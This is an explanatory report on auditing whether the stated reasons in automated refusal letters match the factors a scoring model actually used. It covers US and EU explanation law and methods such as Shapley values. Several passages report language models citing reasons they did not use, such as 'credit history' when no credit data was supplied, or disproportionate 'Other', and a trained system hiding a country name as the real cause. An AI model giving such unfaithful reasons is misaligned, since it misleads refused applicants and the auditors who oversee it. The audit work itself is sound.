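# Auditing the Reasons Given for Automated Decisions: Testing Whether They Match the Factors the Model Used

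## What a stated reason claims and how it can be false

Automated systems screen applications for loans, jobs, university places and public benefits, and rejected applicants often receive a short list of reasons. A separate program, or a language model asked for an explanation, usually selects these reasons after the decision has been made, so they may not match the factors that produced the refusal. A reason audit systematically checks whether they match by comparing the reasons people received with the model's behaviour and the stored record of each decision.

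### One refusal in numbers

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and its letter gives only one reason, "too many recent inquiries". An inquiry is the entry a credit bureau makes in someone's file when a lender asks to see it. The wording is ordinary. The checklist in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, where the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes sample refusal letters, includes "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". The applicant did apply to five lenders that spring, so the stated reason sounds true.

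The bank used a scoring model, which calculates a numerical score from a fixed list of inputs, and compared the score with a cut-off. The inputs are facts about the applicant, such as card balances or missed payments. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a study by the US nonprofit FinRegLab with Stanford researchers, tested models ranging from a logistic regression with more than forty inputs to a neural network trained on several hundred.

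Logistic regression, the traditional technique, computes its score as log-odds. If the probability of default is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds $L$ are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20 percent chance of default gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39. The way back is $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$. The scale is convenient because contributions add up on it: 0.69 more log-odds doubles the odds of default, wherever the applicant started. A higher number is worse for the applicant. With invented figures, the refused applicant's score looks like this:

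| Part of the score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value, with none of the problems below | −3.20 |
| Card balances close to the limit | +1.10 |
| One missed payment last year | +0.69 |
| Five recent inquiries | +0.02 |
| Total | −1.39 |

The bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 5 percent (a log-odds of −2.94). Removing the five inquiries lowers the prediction only from 19.9 to 19.6 percent, so the bank would still refuse the applicant.

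A stated reason is not false just because removing that factor alone would leave the refusal in place. Without the missed payment the prediction is 11.1 percent, and without the card balances it is 7.7 percent, so the applicant is refused in either case. With both removed, it is 4.0 percent and the applicant passes, so both are real grounds for the refusal. The inquiries differ because they add almost nothing to the prediction, and removing them never changes the outcome, whichever of the other two factors are also removed.

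*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a case under US public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. A language model gave the assets as the reason for the refusal. That reason was true, but a family that brought its assets below the limit would still be refused because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar examined, acting on any one correct reason would still have led to refusal in at least 95 percent of the cases with two or more independent grounds. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates among real applicants. Whether acting on a reason would help is worth knowing, but it is a separate question from whether the reason is true.

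The invented applicant is also plausible. According to FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, inquiries fall outside the four most influential factors 89 percent of the time and rank first in only 0.4 percent of cases. Those figures describe consumers in general, not refused applicants, but they give some reason to question a lender whose letters routinely list inquiries first.

### Faithful, plausible, justified

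A stated reason is a factor that a decision-maker cites to the affected person as a basis for the decision. A factor can be one input or a group of related inputs. For example, "card balances" may cover half a dozen separate figures. A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the decision by something other than the computation that made the decision. The alternative is to read the reasons from the model itself, as with the table above.

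An audit tests whether a stated reason is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Researchers have several competing formal measures of faithfulness, but this definition is enough to sort the cases here. A pseudo-explanation, such as the inquiries letter, is a stated reason that reads as an account of the decision but does not match what the model's output depended on, whether by design or by accident.

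People easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing they find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this confusion is dangerous and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. The judge would be more wary of an explanation that looked absurd.

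Jacovi and Goldberg also show why user tests cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. A text classifier's explanations might highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that look better, and their own decisions would improve, yet every highlight would be a false statement about what the classifier relied on. Asking experienced loan officers whether a sample of refusal letters "makes sense" has the same problem, because the officers would be measuring plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would not need it. They apply the same rule to models advertised as interpretable by design, because that claim also has to be tested.

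Their other main point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will deviate from that process for some inputs. This seems right for explanation methods, and it means that one counter-example is not enough to reject a method. The point is a weaker defense of an individual letter, because a letter with one stated reason makes a definite claim about one decision, and that claim can simply be false.

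*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which reports what actually happened in the process that led to the decision, from a justification, which offers reasons that the affected person could accept as legitimate. "You missed a payment" may be an accurate explanation that the applicant finds unfair, because the payment fell due during a stay in hospital. A decision-maker may also offer acceptable reasons in place of the true ones. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says this supports the local economy, when it actually uses the address to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates.

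The example also shows a limit of reason audits. If that company's letter gave "place of residence" as the reason, it would pass the audit, because the address did decide the outcome. The auditor cannot tell from the model's behaviour why the company wanted such a filter. An accurate reason can still be a bad ground for a decision, so confirming that the reasons are accurate does not show that the decisions are fair.

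### Five ways a reason can fail

False inclusion means naming a factor on which the decision did not depend, as the bank did with the inquiries. Language models provide clearer examples. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in the neighbourhood data. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose reasons for any refusal from the official list of nine codes. The prompt contained no credit information, so any refusal citing "credit history" gave a false reason, which can be established without a statistical test. Among applications from majority-Black areas of Georgia that it refused in both versions, the finance-tuned model cited credit history 52.6 percent of the time with the majority-Black area's data and 45.9 percent of the time with a majority-White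 area's data.

Omission means leaving out a factor that affected the decision at least as much as those named. The bank's letter omits the card balances. In the mortgage experiment, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7 percent of applications from majority-Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0 percent of the same applications with a majority-White area filled in. The neighbourhood data therefore decided whether at least a fifth of them were approved or refused. None of the nine codes names the neighbourhood, so the model could indicate the true reason only by ticking "Other". The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain because the models were small, and the lack of credit scores and savings in the files may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood.

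A letter can name the right factor but give the wrong direction. For example, a lender might write "credit history too short" to someone whose long history had raised the predicted risk. This should be uncommon in a simple additive model. FinRegLab notes that in the most complex credit models, a factor's effect can vary in size and direction with the circumstances. A phrase fixed in advance for each factor will therefore sometimes be backwards. US lenders can avoid the problem by leaving the direction out, though the applicant then learns less. The official commentary on the notice rules, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets them write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

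Some stated reasons are too vague to test. The clearest example is "Other", which contains nothing that an applicant could dispute or an auditor could compare with the file. In the mortgage experiment, among the New York applications that Mistral-7B refused in both versions, it gave "Other" for 51.3 percent when the area was majority-Hispanic and 7.7 percent when it was majority-White. It makes sense to count such reasons separately, as untestable, because counting them as correct would reward a lender for giving no specific reason.

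Finally, a stated reason can accurately describe one stage of the decision when a different stage determined the outcome. Many lenders combine a score with fixed rules and a human review. Suppose an applicant passes the score, but a loan officer refuses the loan because the employer never confirmed the job, and the letter lists the weakest factors in the score. Those factors did lower the score, but they didn't lead to the refusal, and testing the scoring model alone would not reveal the error. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed, and if a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

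A reason can be false in any of these five ways without bad intent. A lender may buy a tool that selects reasons and trust it in good faith. FinRegLab tested tools from seven vendors alongside open-source ones and found that some gave reliable information about a model, though no tool performed best on every regulatory task. Workload also contributes. French university departments can face 500 to 1,000 appeals a year from rejected applicants who want to know why they were rejected. Tajouri and colleagues cite research on how this leads universities to send automated replies that legal and academic staff have drafted in advance.

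Putting a reason into plain language can also make it false. Tajouri and colleagues use the example of a credit model whose only threshold is on the predicted probability of default. Yet one of their sample letters tells the applicant that a monthly income of 900 euros is below a required minimum of 1,200. The letter is only meant to illustrate a format, but if a bank using that model sent it, the bank would be citing a minimum income that the model does not have.

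Training can have the same effect. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that rates film reviews and highlights words as the reasons for each rating. It is trained partly on highlights chosen by people. In a review containing both "Iran" and "disappointed", "Iran" drives the negative rating, and swapping it for "Hawaii" would make the rating positive. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the system learns to highlight "disappointed" instead, even though nobody asked it to hide anything.

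Instructing a model to be fair can widen the gap between the reasons it gives for majority-Black and majority-White areas. Agarwal and colleagues told the models to decide without bias and in line with US fair-lending law. Among the Illinois applications that Qwen2.5-7B refused in both versions, it then returned "Other" for 68.1 percent when the area was majority-Black and 41.7 percent when it was majority-White, a gap of 26.4 percentage points. Without the instruction, the figures were 61.1 and 46.2 percent, a gap of 14.9 points. The size of this shift is somewhat uncertain because all four models received their prompts in one generic chat format instead of their own, which may have changed how strongly the instruction affected them.

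### The order of work in an audit

Deciding what a reason means before testing it matters mainly because an auditor who sees the results first can often find some interpretation under which the reason passes.

1. Fix the standard. The auditor writes down what the reasons have to achieve, for instance that every one is true and that no principal reason is missing. This takes some interpretation even where a law applies. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the US statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well.
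2. Fix the claim. One can judge accuracy only against a definite claim, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, and a bare list of factors does not settle its own meaning. Take "missed payment" in the example above. If it means that the applicant would have passed without the missed payment, it is false. If it means that the missed payment was enough for a refusal even with everything else in order, it is true, since the prediction would then have been 7.5 percent.
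3. Secure the decision trace, which is the stored record of the inputs, versions, rules, outputs and human steps that produced the decision. The auditor then runs the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the model, a step known as replay. If the score that comes back is not −1.39, any further test concerns some other model.
4. Test. The basic tool is the replacement test: change one factor or a group of factors, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes.
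5. Sample. One false letter proves that the process can fail, and says little about how often. For a rate, the auditor needs a set of decisions that the lender did not hand-pick.
6. Report the failures by class, with the untestable reasons counted apart, and next to them the standard and the claim from the first two steps, so that a reader who prefers another reading can see what would change.

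## The laws that require accurate reasons

The standard for an audit usually comes from the law that requires the decision-maker to give reasons, and these laws differ. US credit law requires a lender to disclose the actual reasons for refusing credit. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of how an automated system used their data. Some newer laws may require little more than a description of the system's role in the decision, which a letter can provide without giving any of the true reasons.

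### Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending in the United States and entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. Regulation B sets out detailed rules for applying the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the regulation and its numbered official comments. The Act protects lenders from liability when they follow these comments in good faith.

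Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Some applicants who have to request the reasons never do, so an auditor who collects only the letters containing reasons will miss those refusals.

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation requires lenders to give specific reasons and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or policies, or just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank in the earlier example therefore could not write that the applicant's predicted chance of default was too high, although that was true.

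The comments contain most of the requirements an auditor can test. Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The letter about recent inquiries might meet that requirement, because the bank's model scored the five inquiries, which added 0.02 to the log-odds. The letter still fails because inquiries were not a principal reason, and because it omits the card balances and the missed payment, which were. Comment 9(b)(2)-4 forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. An auditor who checks only whether each stated factor is among the model's inputs would therefore pass a letter that breaks the rule.

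Comment 9(b)(2)-4 also requires a lender to disclose the true reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile". The lender may not replace it with a reason that sounds more plausible but is less faithful to the actual decision.

Regulation B doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB says in its comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender treats this as an instruction to always print four, its program will pad the letter of an applicant with two real grounds and may omit a principal reason from the letter of an applicant with six. The regulation also defines a principal reason loosely, and the comments set no minimum size for a factor's effect, so the auditor has to choose a threshold and state it. The gap between 0.69 and 0.02 makes this easy in the bank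 example, but a factor worth 0.30 would leave room for argument.

Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant with average scores, and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. The comment on accuracy still applies to the reasons selected, whichever method the lender uses.

A few of the other comments catch particular kinds of false reason:

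- If a scoring model neither approves nor refuses an applicant, and a loan officer then refuses after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both stages.
- A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.
- When one notice covers refusals by several lenders and gives the reasons, it has to show which reasons belong to which lender.

The last comment on reasons suggests how the inquiries letter might have come about innocently. Under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the credit score, but the lender's own model may treat that score as one input among hundreds or combine it with facts that the credit bureau never saw. If a program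 copied the bureau's key factors into the lender's reasons, the letter could easily blame inquiries for the refusal. The CFPB's comment states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons under ECOA. An auditor can look for this copying by counting how often the lender's reasons are identical to the bureau's key factors.

### What examiners found, and what regulators have punished

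CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders that used complex credit scoring models, some with more than a thousand variables. Many of these variables were of kinds that lenders have not traditionally used in scoring. Examiners reviewed the lenders' refusal notices and found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure the notices complied with the law, including in how they chose the reasons when a refusal was based on the model's score. The lenders had also never validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

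Examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders changed their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

The CFPB's report shows that at least one lender was sending out reasons from a very large model with no evidence that they were right, and that nobody outside the lender could have known this from the letters. The CFPB did not report that any particular letter was false. It also gave no error rate, and it refers to institutions in the plural to keep them anonymous, warning that a finding may concern only one. The report therefore does not show how common the problem was.

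Public enforcement over inaccurate reasons seems to be rare, and the clearest case involved decisions made by employees. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million over its treatment of credit card applicants whom employees took to be Armenian American, often because of their surnames. The CFPB found that employees refused these applicants on that basis and then gave them false reasons. A replacement test on a scoring model would have missed this discrimination because it happened in the human part of the process.

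In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an algorithmic model in its underwriting. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons, although much of the case concerned discrimination and weak testing of the model. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the notices were inaccurate or what evidence would have proved it. Auditors still have very little case law on how inaccurate a reason must be to break the law.

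### The US position at the end of 2026

The CFPB explained how it read the law on AI and refusal notices in two guidance documents called circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said a lender could not use the excuse that its algorithm was too complex to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the checklist in its sample letters when that item did not accurately describe the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

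The CFPB withdrew them in a batch of 67 documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the CFPB planned to keep reviewing which documents to retain. The batch did not include the official comments on Regulation B, so the accuracy requirement still stands.

The withdrawal did weaken the explicit duty to check explanation methods. In its January 2025 report, the CFPB wrote that lenders using post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the accuracy of those methods, citing a footnote in the 2022 circular. Without the circular, that duty has to follow from the accuracy requirement itself. A lender might now argue that it must send accurate reasons but need not prove in advance that its method produces them. This argument would help the lender little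 once an audit had found letters with false reasons, but it could make it harder to insist on validation beforehand.

CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of 22 April 2026 that changed Regulation B. The rule removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not impose liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes aimed at particular groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons in refusal notices, and the CFPB still lists notification among the topics the regulation covers. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, gives its effective date as 21 July 2026.

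The change does affect what an auditor can do with some findings. Suppose neighbourhood data decide many of a lender's refusals, as they did for some of the models in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A gap in approval rates between neighbourhoods no longer violates Regulation B because of its effect alone. But if the lender's refusal letters never mention the neighbourhood, they omit a principal reason, which is still a violation.

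A second rule, issued on 1 May 2026, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small business loans, so outside researchers will not be able to use that data to compare different lenders' reasons. Small business applicants keep their right to reasons, but anyone who wants to check those reasons will have to get them from the lender or the applicants.

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their older guidance on model risk. The same OCC bulletin rescinded the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, quotes the bulletin as placing generative and agentic AI outside its scope. The bulletin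 therefore does not guide a bank that has a language model write its refusal reasons, though the bank owes its applicants the same accuracy under Regulation B as any other lender.

On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. In *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters that examiners should not treat AI as a unique risk and that the OCC does not expect banks to set separate risk limits for it. Examiners should consider how a bank uses AI and the bank's size and complexity. The framework is not legally binding, although banks usually follow such guidance closely.

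Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group had called a week earlier for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives most refused applicants something close to the guaranteed explanation. The audits would be new, and they seem the more useful demand, because a right to accurate reasons does little for applicants who cannot tell whether theirs are accurate.

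PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a different concern, raised the same month by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, that data on applicants' rent and jobs may act as a stand-in for unfair lending when lenders use them to assess risk. A reason audit would catch this only in part. If the model relied on rental history, a letter giving that reason would be accurate, however strongly rental history tracks race. The article also notes that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender got the record. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender has to identify the company that supplied it. The auditor can check that name against the file, but the lender must still give the reason for the refusal.

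### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, people disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

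The Court of Justice largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

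The words "actually applied" make the ruling useful to an auditor, because a company cannot satisfy it by explaining a procedure it did not use, however clear the explanation is. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An auditor can check that claim directly with a replacement test. For the refused borrower in the earlier example, the bank would have to name the missed payment and the card balances together.

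Unlike Regulation B, the ruling does not expressly forbid leaving out a principal reason, so an auditor would have to argue that an explanation missing an important factor does not convey the logic involved. The right also applies only on request and only to solely automated decisions. The earlier *SCHUFA* judgment, of December 2023, made the second condition easier to meet by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score.

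Companies often reply that their scoring method is a trade secret. Under the ruling in C-203/22, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. The authority or court may therefore see evidence that the applicant cannot.

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, adds a right specific to lending. It applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part in the decision. The consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask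 the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It takes effect through national laws, so the auditor needs the wording of the relevant one. The directive requires explanations to be clear but does not use the word "accurate". A false explanation would probably not count as an explanation of the assessment, but a lender and an auditor could disagree about how much detail "logic" requires.

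Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A company could explain the system's role by saying that it ranked the applicants and a manager chose from the top twenty. Only the requirement to explain the "main elements" might cover the factors that counted against a particular person, and the Act does not define that phrase. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for many refused borrowers the GDPR or the Consumer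 Credit Directive will matter more.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for Annex III systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covered the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets the duties for them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but a company could argue that the right to an explanation cannot apply until the classification does. An auditor who wants to rely on Article 86 should first check the dates in the current consolidated text of Article 113.

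### Colorado and the scope of each law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI decisions, covering fields such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. As first enacted, it required companies to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how, and how much, the AI system contributed and the type and source of the data. That would have extended something like the US credit standard to job applicants and tenants.

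The legislature amended the law before those duties began, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to be narrower, requiring a plain-language account of the decision and the system's role instead of the principal reasons. Auditors should confirm this in the enacted text, because it determines whether leaving out a factor violates the law. Lenders in Colorado must comply with Regulation B regardless.

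| Law | Factors used | Completeness | The system's role | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Yes: reasons must accurately describe factors actually considered or scored | Yes: no principal reason left out | Indirectly: reasons must come from the stage that led to the refusal | Now |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after C-203/22 | Yes: procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Only by argument | Yes | Now, on request, for solely automated decisions |
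| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Largely: logic of the assessment | Not expressly | Yes: significance and effects on the decision | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Perhaps, as "main elements" of the decision | Not expressly | Yes | 2 August 2026 in the original text; check for postponement |
| Colorado, as amended | Apparently not as principal reasons | Apparently not | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

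## How reasons are produced from a scoring model

A reason generator is the method or program that selects the stated reasons for a decision. It is applied to the scoring model and has its own settings, so two lenders with identical models can give the same applicant different reasons. An auditor needs to know which method the lender uses and how its staff configured it, because the methods measure slightly different things and fail in different ways.

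Most methods compare the refused applicant with another applicant, real or constructed, called the reference case. The choice of reference case can determine which reason comes first.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard is a scoring model simple enough to print on a page. It divides each factor into categories and gives each category a number of points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders usually set the points. They divide a category's share of past defaulters by its share of non-defaulters and take the natural logarithm. If 30 percent of defaulters and 12 percent of non-defaulters used most of their credit card limit, the value is ln(30/12) = 0.92. A logistic regression then gives each factor a multiplier that accounts for the other factors on the scorecard.

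Both selection methods in the CFPB's comments pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with other people. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other with all applicants. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant from the earlier example, using invented averages. All figures are in log-odds, and higher is worse.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, barely passing | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
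|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Missed payments | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Inquiries | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Card balances rank first when the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, and the missed payment ranks first when the comparison is with all applicants. High balances are common among this bank's applicants, so this applicant's balances look less unusual in the larger group. If nearly all applicants had high balances, the letters could leave out this factor even though high balances caused many of the refusals. Comparing with applicants who barely passed is less likely to omit a factor in this way.

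The lender also decides how far above the cut-off still counts as barely passing, and when to calculate the averages. The CFPB lets lenders use averages from the time they developed the scorecard, so the reference case may be based on people who applied years ago.

### Shapley values

A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so each factor's contribution to the score is clear. More complex models contain interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and the joint effect has to be divided between them. Shapley values are the most common way to do this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

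The method starts from a reference case and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. Since the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. If $K$ is the set of all factors and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the factors in group $S$ have the applicant's values, the share of factor $k$ is

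$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $k$.

Two factors can be switched in only two orders. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one in which a missed payment raises the log-odds more for someone with high card balances. The log-odds are −3.20 with neither problem, −2.10 with high balances alone, −2.51 with a missed payment alone and −1.01 with both. Switching the balances adds 1.10 if done first and 1.50 if done second, so their share is the average, 1.30. The missed payment adds 0.69 or 1.09, so its share is 0.89. The shares add up to 2.19, the whole gap between −3.20 and −1.01.

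A Shapley value is therefore one factor's share of the gap between two scores. It doesn't predict how much the score would change if the applicant fixed the problem. Paying off the cards would lower this applicant's log-odds by 1.50, which is more than the Shapley value of 1.30.

This difference can keep an important factor out of a letter. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Credit history and card use each get a Shapley share of 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the card use figure was a mistake in the credit file, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, but the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it. Whether having the largest share makes a reason "principal"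 is a separate question about what the claim means.

### True to the model or true to the data

The formula doesn't specify which values should replace the factors outside $S$. The two-factor example took them from a single fixed profile. SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, usually averages over many records instead, and the operator can choose those records in two ways. Independent replacement draws the missing values from the data without regard to the applicant's other values, while conditional replacement draws only values that tend to occur alongside them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that independent replacement describes the model and conditional replacement describes patterns in the data.

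The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, and its log-odds rise by 1 for every standard deviation above the average. The model does not use inquiries, but they have a correlation of 0.8 with missed payments. If an applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, independent replacement attributes the full 1.0 to missed payments and nothing to inquiries.

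With conditional replacement, learning the number of inquiries first raises the expected number of missed payments by 0.8 standard deviations, which raises the expected score by 0.8. Learning it after the number of missed payments adds nothing. Inquiries therefore get the average of the two, 0.4, and missed payments get the other 0.6. The program would list inquiries as the second reason for a refusal even though the model never used them, and the letter would break Regulation B's accuracy rule.

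Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Conditional replacement still attributed part of the predictions to body mass index, which correlates with waist size and other inputs that the model used.

They also trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's factors by both methods. They then set the factors to their average values, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was almost bound to favour independent replacement. In a linear model, a factor's independent Shapley value equals the change from setting that factor to its average.

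Independent replacement has a drawback too, because it can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a large card balance and no credit card, and the model's output for such a record may mean little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. In their simulated search for genes that affect a drug response, conditional replacement found more of the true causes. Independent replacement is the better default for a refusal letter, because the letter is about the lender's own model. Conditional replacement can still help an investigator find inputs that stand in for race or another characteristic left out of the model.

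An auditor should check the setting in the lender's code, because the names are unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that the original SHAP paper defined its values conditionally but approximated them with independent replacement, which is technically called "interventional". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists work by Aas and by Frye as interventional, while Chen and colleagues list earlier work by both as conditional.

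### The Wells Fargo procedure

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts a simpler version, baseline Shapley, to refusal letters. The work was done at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. In baseline Shapley, $v(S)$ is the score of a record that combines the applicant's values for the factors in $S$ with one approved reference profile's values for the rest. The lender ranks the factors by their shares of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, and reports those with the largest shares.

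The calculation needs $2^K$ model runs for $K$ factors. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 factors manageable, which means roughly a million runs per applicant. If a model has more inputs than that, they recommend combining those that measure nearly the same thing.

They demonstrated the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 card customers with ten inputs. The model refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 25 percent. For an applicant at 85.8 percent, the four largest shares were:

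- 31.3 percent for accounts at least 30 days late in the past year
- 28.9 percent for the total amount past due
- 26.5 percent for the age of the credit file
- 16.6 percent for late accounts in the past six months

Three of the four are about late payment. If the lender reported only two reasons, both would be about late payment and the age of the file would be missing. Nair and colleagues therefore combined the ten inputs into five factors and repeated the calculation. Late payment then accounted for 75.7 percent of the gap and the age of the file for 30.2 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because balances and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

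Grouping also avoids creating some impossible applicants. Card limit, balance and percentage used are linked by arithmetic, so Sudjianto and Burakov always replace the three together. They did not check whether combinations across groups were plausible, and one person's late-payment history can still be inconsistent with another person's accounts.

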